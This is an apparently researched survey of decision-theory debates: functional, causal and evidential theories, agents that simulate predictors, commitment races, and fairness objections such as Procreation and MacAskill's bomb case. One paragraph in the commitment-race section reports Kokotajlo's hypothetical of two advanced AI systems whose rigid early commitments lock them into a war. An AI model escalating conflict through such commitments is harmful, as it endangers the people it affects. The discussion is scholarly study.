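*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a bounded relative of FairBot that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. When two such programs play each other, they cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of cooperation in the proof checker Lean, with a system that automatically writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

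A causal theorist can accept all of this. Submitting a program causes the opponent's program to read it and respond, so if the opponent will be FairBot, CDT recommends submitting FairBot rather than a program that always defects. FairBot's behavior conflicts with CDT only once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, because it then cooperates when it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues deny that their theorems show that rational agents will cooperate, because the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may need impossibly long computations.

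### How good the proof-searching agents are

Newcomb's problem, the twin case and retro blackmail all fit this language when the predictions are perfect. Cases that involve chance, such as counterfactual mugging or those with a fallible Predictor, also fit if the world program returns an average payoff. But whoever writes the program must then decide which probabilities depend on A. In the smoking lesion, a programmer who thinks the lesion is independent of the agent's reasoning will write the same chance of cancer whatever A returns, and the agent will smoke. The language can't be neutral between EDT and FDT, because this code leaves out the correlation that makes an EDT agent refrain from smoking.

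A problem is fair here if the payoff depends only on what the agent outputs, not on how it arrives at that output. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares the proof-searching agent with any rival theory that can be written in the same language. On a provably fair problem, the agent does at least as well as the rival if the agent's axioms can prove which act the rival chooses and what the rival gets. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, so it either reaches the rival's outcome and matches it, or stops earlier at a better one. A comment on the post adds that a strong enough axiom of consistency would suffice, without special axioms for each rival.

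The guarantee covers Newcomb's problem when the Predictor runs the agent's program, but not when the Predictor has to prove what the agent will do. For example, one world could pay if it is provable in arithmetic that the agent takes one box, and another if it is provable that the agent takes two. A program that always takes one box wins in the first world, and one that always takes two wins in the second, but no agent whose acts depend only on what is provable can win in both. For that, it would have to be provable that the agent acts differently in the two worlds. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the agent would act the same way in both. Since this is itself provable in arithmetic, a proof that the agent acts differently would yield a proof that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that consistent arithmetic cannot contain such a proof.

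Barasz and colleagues show that if two agents of their type ever behave differently, a third program exists that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, which makes it hard to define a best agent. Their *TrollBot*, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it defects against PrudentBot. The researchers doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal definition of a best agent that would let them ignore it.

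### A worst-case learner in Newcomb's problem

The agents so far are given the code of their world, but a learning agent normally has to discover how its rewards depend on its behaviour. Many learning programs do this by estimating the value of each act. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues that such programs can settle only on ratifiable policies in environments with a Predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

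Aryal and colleagues built an agent that follows *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents that can't put a probability on every hypothesis. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy.

Their clear box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the Predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent may randomise, taking one box with probability p. A Predictor of accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which for α = 0.99 is the 0.98p + 0.01 given above. Always taking one box is worth 10α dollars on average, and always taking both is worth 11 − 10α. The two are equal at α = 0.55, and randomising is never worth more than the better of them.

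Aryal and colleagues varied the Predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent correctly took both boxes when the accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above. With a perfect Predictor, taking one box earns $10 an episode and taking both earns $1.

The experiment shows that the code works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The agent knew the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to apply its worst-case rule to. It took one box because its model made the forecast depend on its policy, and any updateless agent with that model would have done the same. Aryal and colleagues supplied the formula linking policy to forecast as part of the model, and nobody yet knows how an FDT agent could learn it. They write that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but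 they argue for this without reporting any trials of CDT or EDT agents in this environment. They also acknowledge that EDT recommends one box here, though in their view for the wrong reason.

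## When the agent can simulate its predictor

The proof-searching agent relies on an imaginary oracle. Without one, the outcome depends on how much each party can compute, and an agent with more computing power can end up poorer. Gary Drescher proposed the standard example, usually called "agent simulates predictor", in April 2010. He distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

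The boxes and prizes are the usual ones. The agent is an updateless program with enormous computing power, and the Predictor is a much smaller program. One program can simulate another if it has only slightly more computing time, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out, but this Predictor has far less time than the agent. It has to forecast from what it knows in general about the agent's decision theory and resources. The agent, on the other hand, has the Predictor's code and can run it from start to finish. The trap then closes in five steps:

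1. The agent runs the Predictor's code and finds out what the forecast is.
2. It now treats the forecast as a mathematical fact, as settled as the sum of two numbers, which its own decision can't alter.
3. Given either forecast, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both.
4. The Predictor can't carry out step 1, but it can see that steps 2 and 3 lead to two-boxing whatever the agent finds. It leaves box B empty.
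5. The agent collects $1,000.

The Predictor is right, and it needed little computing power because the same short argument applies whichever forecast it makes. An updateless agent too weak to run the Predictor's code would have treated the forecast as depending on its decision, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it runs the simulation. An EDT agent takes one box if it hasn't worked out the forecast and two if it has, so it would pay up to $999,000 to be unable to run the code, provided the Predictor foresaw this. Being unable to run the code serves the same purpose as the blindfold in the transparent-box problem. The updateless agent didn't need the blindfold there, but it does need to be unable to run the code here.

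### Computing as a kind of observing

In Drescher's case, the updateless agent deduces the forecast from code it had from the start. It hasn't observed anything, so a rule of ignoring observations doesn't help. Computing the forecast does the same harm as seeing the money. Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi raises the same difficulty. The updateless approach assumes an agent that is uncertain only about the world, and nobody has a good way to combine it with uncertainty about mathematics. *Embedded Agency* lists "logical updatelessness" among the main open problems of decision theory.

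A rule that the agent should ignore observations but may use mathematics would give the wrong answer here, and Drescher doubts that the two can be separated. Someone who feeds a conjecture to a theorem-proving program and reads that it is true has learned a piece of mathematics by looking at a screen. One can also regard the whole universe as a computer working out the consequences of its laws, in which case seeing $1,000,000 in a box is a way of learning a result of that computation.

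Ranking policies still helps if they assign acts to computed forecasts as well as to things seen. There are four of them:

| If it computes "one box" | If it computes "two boxes" | Payoff if the Predictor is right whenever it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 or $1,000, since either forecast would be correct |
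| Take both | Take one | $1,001,000 or $0, since neither forecast would be correct |

The first policy is clearly better than the second. But to adopt it, the agent must choose a row before it knows which column it is in, and it must be willing to take one box even if its simulation shows that the box is empty.

One objection to the whole case is that the agent made its real decision when it ran the simulation. If its character already ensured that it would run the code and then take both boxes, the choice that mattered came earlier, and the case is only a more complicated version of Parfit's hitchhiker. This objection has some force. But an agent that begins by searching for every proof it can find never deliberates about whether to run the code, so there is no earlier decision for a theory to advise on. Running the code isn't the mistake either, since an agent on the first row can run it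 and still get the million. One could even design boxes that open only with a password obtained by simulating the Predictor. The agent would then have to learn the forecast and keep that knowledge out of its choice.

### A version with proofs

The post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows how a weak program can forecast a strong one by giving the two different strengths. The agent searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The Predictor searches only proofs up to a fixed length, but it uses the axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

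The agent can check every step the Predictor takes, so it can use arithmetic to work out the forecast and how much two-boxing pays. The Predictor can show in a short proof that the agent will therefore take both boxes whatever the forecast is, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If the two swap strengths, so that the agent has the strong axioms and a limit on proof length, the agent can prove that the Predictor will forecast one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent then takes one box and gets the million.

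In the losing version, the agent's axioms can't prove that the Predictor's axioms are consistent. A commenter on the post grants that two-boxing might then be the right response, since the agent has no grounds for trusting the forecast. The commenter still worries that the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing and finds no proof that it would pay $1,000,000.

One remedy is to limit the length of the agent's proofs. Suppose the Predictor fills box B whenever it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. If the agent considers only proofs much shorter than the Predictor can check, it can't work out the forecast, but it can prove that the Predictor will be able to retrace its short search. One-boxing then provably earns more. But someone has to set the limit in advance with this Predictor in mind, and the limited agent loses whatever else it could have done with longer proofs. It would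 be better if the agent could avoid long proofs on its own when relying on them leads to only $1,000. The standard proof-searching agent can prove that this will happen, but it can't act on that conclusion because it simply uses the best proof it finds.

### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) has the agent think a little, choose a policy, and only then think hard. The agent uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on what will turn out to be provable. If the agent has time for n steps, it first runs the market for a much smaller number, f(n), such as the logarithm of n. With a million steps, it might choose after about twenty. The policy is a program that takes the agent's beliefs after all n steps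 and returns an act.

Suppose the Predictor has g(n) steps, fewer than n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the Predictor can compute the agent's choice of policy, but not everything the agent computes later. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know the forecast and can see that the forecast will depend on the policy, so it picks one-boxing. If the Predictor fills the box whenever it puts the chance of one-boxing at 95% or more, the agent does slightly better by taking both boxes almost one time in twenty, for an average of about $1,000,050.

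Demski calls this "a dirty trick". It works only if f makes the agent use beliefs that are already sensible but don't yet include the fact it needs to be ignorant of. The theory behind logical inductors guarantees good beliefs in the long run but almost nothing about early ones. A slower-growing f protects the agent against weaker Predictors and lets it pay in counterfactual muggings that depend on easier calculations, but it also makes the agent rely on early beliefs for longer. No single f is slow enough for every case, because for any f that keeps growing there could be an even weaker Predictor whose forecast the agent has computed before it chooses.

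Adding stages doesn't remove the difficulty. A very early self could choose how a slightly later self will choose the policy, but Martín Soto points out in a comment that this gives more protection only by making the first self's decisions sillier. He thinks the problem has no general solution. To know which facts it should avoid learning, an agent must either have already thought about them or have started with lucky beliefs.

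According to Demski, no choice of f helps in the following case. The agent occasionally acts at random to find out what its options are worth. A troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 5 and being blown up 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing means being blown up. It would then never choose to cross, so any crossing would be an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem that makes it provable. However slowly f grows, the agent eventually finds this argument and stays put, earning 5 instead of 10.

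### Learning to be predictable

Other proposals let the agent learn from a long series of such problems. An ordinary agent with a logical inductor gradually and wrongly learns to take both boxes every time. It finds out what one-boxing and two-boxing pay partly through random experiments, which the Predictor is too weak to foresee. In those experiments the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more.

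*Asymptotic decision theory* compares whole strategies instead. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the agent considers several models of its situation, each a function that takes an agent as input and returns a payoff. It rejects models that give the wrong payoff when the agent itself is the input, picks the most promising of the rest, and copies the strategy that scores best in that model. In the correct model, the strategy "always take one box" replaces the agent in both the actual choice and the Predictor's reasoning, so it scores $1,000,000.

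The theory can handle only a finite list of models. With an infinite list, an agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be another model in which the next press brings a reward. An agent that follows the theory also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and nobody has proved that it does as well as it should even when limited to the models on its list.

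*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that ADT also fails in Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each copy of the agent would adopt a model in which its opponent adapts to whatever it does, drive straight on, and crash. The 2018 writeup replies that this argument confuses an agent that has one model with an agent that has three. After enough crashes, the agent would discard that model and swerve. That seems a sufficient answer for a repeated game, though it doesn't prevent the crashes in the first few rounds.

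Infra-Bayesianism, the worst-case theory that Aryal and colleagues tested in the ordinary Newcomb problem, is another candidate. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar problems. With a weak Predictor, the result depends on how the Predictor makes its forecasts. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can discover that one-boxing repeatedly gets the box filled. If it examines the agent's code and ignores past choices, those choices don't affect whether the box is filled, and the agent ends up taking both boxes. Even when the Predictor learns, the agent has no reason to take one box in a round it knows is the last.

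A more interesting variation treats running a program as an act with consequences. Suppose the Predictor tries to simulate the agent each round and succeeds only if the agent has avoided resource-intensive computations. A learner could then find out that the box tends to be full when it computes little and takes one box. This variation comes closest to letting the agent work out how much to compute, but it requires many rounds of learning, whereas Drescher's agent has only one round.

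### When both try to commit first

The same problem appears in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the agent is a superb predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing.

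If the agent had settled its policy before simulating the human, it could have resolved to write 5 whatever he did. A human who knew this would do best to write 5 as well. But the human in the story doesn't know it, so he would still write 9 and both would get nothing. Committing early therefore helps only if the other player learns of it in time to adjust.

Two agents that both understand this have a reason to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. An agent that cares only about consequences will give way to a commitment it has learned of, so whoever commits first can dictate terms. "First" here means first in the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in time. An agent that goes updateless in effect makes many commitments at once, and the longer it studies its opponent beforehand,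 the more likely it is to learn of a commitment it would rather not know about. Each agent is therefore under pressure to decide while it understands little. If both write 9, expecting the other to adapt, neither gets anything.

This can happen even when both agents have good intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but rely on slightly different theories of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they are locked into a war. The same conflict arises in the number game if one player insists on 5 and the other on 6.

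An agent could make greedy demands unprofitable without always refusing them. If it answered a 9 by writing 1 half the time and 5 otherwise, the demand would bring in $4.50 on average, less than the $5 from asking for half. But this too assumes that both players regard half as the fair share. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) sets out research on changes to how agents bargain that would leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Roughly, the agents agree to make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were as harmful as before. This would limit the damage when commitments clash, but it doesn't settle how long either agent should think before committing.

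### Is the weak Predictor fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as a fair test because the forecast depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong doubts that this defence covers Drescher's case. The Predictor can forecast only agents below a certain complexity, so the algorithm seems to matter as well as the decision, and the agent would then lose money because of an ability it has rather than anything it does.

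The replies to Leong disagree. One says that a problem is worth solving if it captures something real, and that this one captures bargaining. Another says that the case fits none of three formal classes of fair problem, including programs with a halting oracle and formulas of provability logic. A third describes a long series of rounds in which the Predictor learns from earlier rounds. Any two agents with the same policy would eventually receive the same forecasts, even if their code differed, so only the policy would matter.

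The complaint that the agent is penalized for its ability holds for only some Predictors. If the Predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't follow the agent's reasoning, a powerful agent loses however it is disposed to choose. In the case Drescher describes, the Predictor does follow the reasoning in outline, so an equally powerful agent that was plainly going to take one box would find the million.

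A further objection is that a Predictor the agent can simulate is no better than a rock, since its output is fixed whatever the agent decides. Drescher accepts that the forecast doesn't depend on the decision in the sense that updateless decision theory then used. But he says the case raises the question of whether that sense is the right one, which the theory can't settle by appeal to its own definition. The objection does hold for some predictors. A one-line program that always leaves the box empty could include a comment saying that it does so only because it knows the agent will take both boxes. The agent should ignore the comment and take the $1,000, but nobody has yet said how detailed a program's model of the agent must be before the agent should take only one box.

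## Cases against functional decision theory, and the dispute over fair tests

Most of the cases so far challenge EDT or CDT. Critics of FDT have devised others in which its followers do badly, and its defenders often reply that these cases are unfair. Whether the defenders are right depends on what makes a test fair and how to measure success, and the two sides disagree about both.

### Procreation

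In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose not existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 1 and a good life 10. Let m be the probability that his father did whatever the son's procedure returns. If it returns "have children", he exists with probability m and is miserable, for an expected value of m × 1. If it returns "have none", he exists only if his father did something else, for an expected value of (1 − m) × 10. The first value is larger when m exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. At 95%, the values are 0.95 and 0.5, so an agent who follows FDT has children. An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes his existence for granted, compares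 1 with 10, and has none.

FDT's defenders usually praise it as a good disposition because predictors treat its followers better. That can't be the reason for having children here, since the father never studied his son's character. The two choices are connected only because both men follow FDT, and the son has to suppose that FDT recommended something different. Someone designing a son to have a happy life would not make him follow FDT.

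A commenter called D suggested a more everyday case with the same feature, and Schwarz refined it. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying she worked out what FDT would advise him to do, and that she would have paid only $10 if the advice had been to keep the money. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because the $11 he is left with is more than the $10 he would have received if FDT advised keeping the money. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20, because Alice based her payment on FDT's advice and not on what he would do.

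One objection to Procreation is that a version with perfect correlation is impossible. If each man exists only because his father followed FDT and had children, each father needs an FDT father of his own, and so on without end. The first man in any such line would have stayed childless because he had no FDT father to consider, and nobody after him would exist. Schwarz answers that he meant the connection to be only probable, since the son merely has reason to believe his father faced the same choice.

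This answer seems sufficient. In a line of twenty men with the same evidence about their fathers, the first would be mistaken and the other nineteen right. A man in that line who put the probability at 95% would be well calibrated, and all twenty would have children.

Another commenter makes the better complaint that the case gives the two theories different problems. Refusing to have children threatens the existence of a son who follows FDT, but not of a son who follows CDT and had an FDT father. If each father had followed the same theory as his son, with m still at 95%, FDT sons would average 0.95 and CDT sons 0.5. In Schwarz's version, the CDT son does well because his father accepted the misery of having children, which the son refuses to do.

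### A bomb in plain view

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), presents a starker case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead Predictor simulated her, put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise left the box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note explaining that it predicted she would take Right and therefore planted the bomb. She is the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of her, and no one will ever predict her choices again.

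CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. If her procedure returned "Left" on seeing the bomb, the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb. Returning "Right" always costs $100, while returning "Left" carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. FDT therefore recommends Left unless such a death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

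MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows the state of the world and what each act will bring her should take the act that brings her the most. An FDT agent also violates this principle when she leaves $1,000 in a transparent box, but in that case she still gets $1 million.

Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post. He compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then complains that it was a bad bet. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that a theory should be judged over everything that might have happened along the way. Agents disposed to take Left practically never see a bomb, and they avoid the $100 loss that agents disposed to take Right always incur.

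The comparison fails because a gambler can't withdraw her stake after the dice land, whereas this agent can still save her life by paying $100. Demski's odds show that a disposition to take Left was the better one to have, but MacAskill can accept this and still say that she should take Right.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, adds that the verdict depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. A real bomb then means that the Predictor made its one mistake, and an updateless agent takes Right like everyone else. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself and not about her copies, she should take Right, because a simulation has nothing to lose and a real person who took Left would burn. Dai's theory can't express this kind of selfishness, since it ranks whole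 histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. He accepts that this is a problem if the theory is meant for humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way.

### When a process becomes a prediction

FDT recommends Left only because the Predictor simulated the agent. MacAskill points out that a Predictor could use much cruder methods. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, it could just ask people where they come from. Nothing in this method resembles the agent's reasoning, so FDT would seem to recommend taking two boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people work this way, and that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on the Predictor's method. Demski is less sure that one should take one box when the prediction is this crude.

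MacAskill bases a further objection on this difference in treatment. Suppose that some physical condition, like the lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that the condition causes the money to appear through a person, who examines the agent, sees that the condition will make the agent take one box, and fills box B. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill then imagines intermediate cases, in which this person only partly understands what she is doing, or in which the condition becomes more like a Predictor one small change at a time. FDT's advice must switch somewhere in the series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference to what the agent should do.

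Demski responds that every theory has switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can reverse the recommendation. But the two acts are worth almost the same there, so it hardly matters which one the agent chooses. FDT's estimate, however, jumps if a process either counts as a model of the agent's reasoning or does not. With a 99% accurate forecast, one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better once the process counts as a model.

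The jump disappears if the agent can be unsure whether the process counts. Let s be her probability that it does. Her expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is then s × $980,000 − $1,000, which rises smoothly with s and is positive when s exceeds about 0.1%. FDT's advice still switches, but at the point where the two acts are equally good.

This repair assumes there is a fact for the agent to be unsure about, which MacAskill also disputes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It runs the same algorithm as ours if foreigners read the sign the other way round, and a different one if they read it as we do. Nothing inside the machine determines which algorithm it runs. Ignoring the sign, on the grounds that anyone who knows one display can work out the other, does not solve the problem, because if any translation is allowed, almost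 any process can be matched with any other. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such matches, and nobody has one. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs also needs such an account.

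### "Why aren't you rich?"

The positive case for FDT rests mainly on how well its agents do, and evidential theorists used a simpler version of this argument first. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up far richer than two-boxers, and everyone can see this before choosing. If an agent only wants money, it is hard to see how a choice that predictably leaves people poor could be rational.

Schwarz's post *Preference Reflection* describes an equally simple argument for the causal theorists' side. A friend who had looked into box B and wanted you to have as much money as possible would tell you to take both boxes, whatever she had seen. You know her advice without meeting her. On this view, one-boxers are richer only because the Predictor rewards irrationality.

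Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this sort of explanation is sometimes right. If other cases have already discredited a theory, its success in one peculiar problem may be an accident of the rewards. But anyone who uses the explanation by itself against a new theory is assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They are right, though one-boxers make the same mistake if they simply assume that the richer group must have chosen rationally.

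The argument from wealth can also be used against FDT. In the smoking lesion problem, people who refrain do far better on average than people who smoke, so one could ask a smoker who follows FDT why she isn't healthy. To avoid this, defenders must compare what would happen if people adopted different theories, as Sjölander's measure does. Yudkowsky and Soares would be glad to hear that a daughter followed FDT, but MacAskill answers that if she might carry a gene for cancer, he would rather hear that she followed EDT.

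### The fairness condition

No theory can do best in every problem, because someone could always decide to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and limit their claim to what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They say that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in these problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses to a rival.

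Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between fair and unfair problems with a rule that always chooses the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. A Predictor could reward exactly the people who follow this rule and punish everyone else. That would be unfair, because the reward depends on how people reach their decisions. The problem would be fair if the Predictor instead rewarded anyone it expected to choose the alphabetically first act, for whatever reason. An FDT agent would then choose that act and collect the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair too, since the Predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box.

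A harder example is Newcomb's Revenge, from Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes look the same as before, but the Predictor has filled box B only if it expected the agent to take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, since refusing the $1,000 gains nothing. If the Predictor is 99% accurate, people who would one-box in the original problem average $11,000, while people who would two-box average $991,000.

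The fairness condition excludes Newcomb's Revenge because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma. Schwarz doesn't see why that makes it less fair than the original Newcomb problem. In both, the Predictor gives a million dollars to people with a certain disposition. In the original, though, the disposition concerns the choice the agent is making, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whereas no way of choosing between the boxes in Newcomb's Revenge would help. But this difference won't matter to a two-boxer, who believes that once the boxes are filled, no choice can bring her the million in either problem.

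Schwarz also asks how anyone could know which of the two problems they are more likely to face. If an updateless agent thought them equally likely, she would plan to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since this would gain her $980,000 in one and lose her $979,000 in the other. A commenter replies that they are not equally likely, because people constantly offer others trust or power based on their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, and hardly anyone rewards others for being untrustworthy. This is plausible, but it supports only the claim that FDT suits the world we live in, which is weaker than the claim that it wins every fair test. Schwarz doubts even the weaker claim, since CDT agents who care about others would often honor that trust too.

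Procreation has prompted a similar exchange. The forum post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues that the miserable FDT son could have done better by following CDT. Heighn, the writer it answers, objects that the son could choose only whether to have children, not which theory to follow. Heighn's argument is stronger if one accepts the fairness condition, because refusing to have children is dangerous for a son who follows FDT but safe for one who follows CDT.

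Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise a case that poses a problem for the condition. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose the copy presses either a red or a green button, and each player wins $100 by pressing the other one. An FDT agent that cannot randomize always matches its copy and wins nothing, while a CDT agent may well win. The prize depends only on which button a player presses, so the game seems to meet the condition even though FDT loses.

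Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, and they admit they have no formal criterion of fairness. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) similarly argues that people who construct cases against FDT, or who object to the idea of fair problems, overlook a symmetry, and that they would never hold another way of making decisions to this standard. Where a mirror-image game exists, the symmetry is a good reason to disregard both games. But it doesn't explain why Newcomb's problem, which two-boxers regard as rigged against them, should still count in FDT's favour.

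In his referee's report, Schwarz objects to the word "depends". Each theory has its own view of what an outcome depends on, and each does best on its own reading:

| Meaning of "depends" | Better in Newcomb's problem | Better in the smoking lesion | Theory that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act causes the outcome | two boxes | smoking | CDT |
| The act is evidence of the outcome | one box | refraining | EDT |
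| The outcome varies with the output of the agent's procedure | one box | smoking | FDT |

On the first reading, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the agent's winnings also depend on what is already in box B. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better over time in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. The table supports him. A test that already includes FDT's view of dependence can't give a causal theorist an independent reason to adopt FDT.

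Demski offers a more exact standard for one-player games against chance. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected value before the game starts, so an updateless agent meets the standard by definition. Standard game theory also requires each part of the strategy to be best from the point where the player carries it out, and updateless theories drop this requirement.

MacAskill objects that such an agent would ignore what it learns. He says that someone who first expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski points out that this is a mistake, because even by her original beliefs, the best policy is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Demski's standard is therefore clear, and it gives sensible advice in this case. But a critic who thinks the agent should pay $100 to avoid the bomb has already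 rejected that standard, because by the agent's original probabilities, the plan of taking Left has almost no expected loss.

### Three ways of keeping score

How well FDT does depends on whether we count outcomes from before or after the agent enters the situation. As in the blackmail cases, Schwarz would compare the theories once the agent is already in the situation. By this measure CDT does better in the bomb case, because its follower loses $100 instead of her life, though she is also far more likely than an FDT agent to face a bomb.

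One can instead count everything that happens to an agent over a lifetime, including the choices other people offer her because of her disposition. Which theory does best then depends on the surroundings, since following FDT would go badly in a society that burned FDT's followers at the stake. MacAskill, who gives this example, adds that following any of the three theories would not give the best lifetime results, because no brain could carry out their calculations at every moment and people do better with rules of thumb.

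MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between measures of success, sometimes averaging over repetitions of one problem and sometimes considering an agent's whole life. He thinks they are mostly seeking the best decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria for which acts are right. Similarly, checkmate decides who wins at chess, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out early. He prefers a "global" CDT, which judges acts and characters separately by their effects, much as Parfit did with the hitchhiker. Demski objects that an agent using CDT would then often choose FDT for its later decisions, while an agent using FDT would choose to keep using it.

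A third measure is how well a theory spreads through a population. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated 10,000 agents who met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. At first, a third of the agents always cooperated, a third followed FDT, and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate only with players who seemed to be FDT agents too.

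In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 a game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. High scorers then reproduced and low scorers died off, and FDT came to dominate. It also did so when it started as a small minority, provided random mutation kept producing new FDT agents. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and had no advantage.

The advantage comes entirely from how FDT agents treat each other. They average 3.85 against defectors, while defectors get 4 from each other, and they earn slightly less than defectors do from unconditional cooperators. Against other FDT agents they average 6.7, while defectors get only 4.3 from FDT agents. Topper's simulation therefore supports the claim that a recognisable group of conditional cooperators can take over a population of defectors. It is weaker evidence for FDT itself, because agents who followed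 CDT except when cooperating with their own kind out of loyalty would have earned the same 6.8.

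## Are the cases coherent and fully specified?

Disputes about whether a test case is fair assume that the case describes a definite situation, but critics have doubted that several cases do. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the smoking lesion problem was confused, and other writers have made similar complaints about Newcomb's problem. Some say that no possible situation fits the story, or that the story never explains what makes the Predictor "reliable". Others say that a predictable agent has no real choice, or that she could falsify a prediction if she could see it.

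### Whether it could happen

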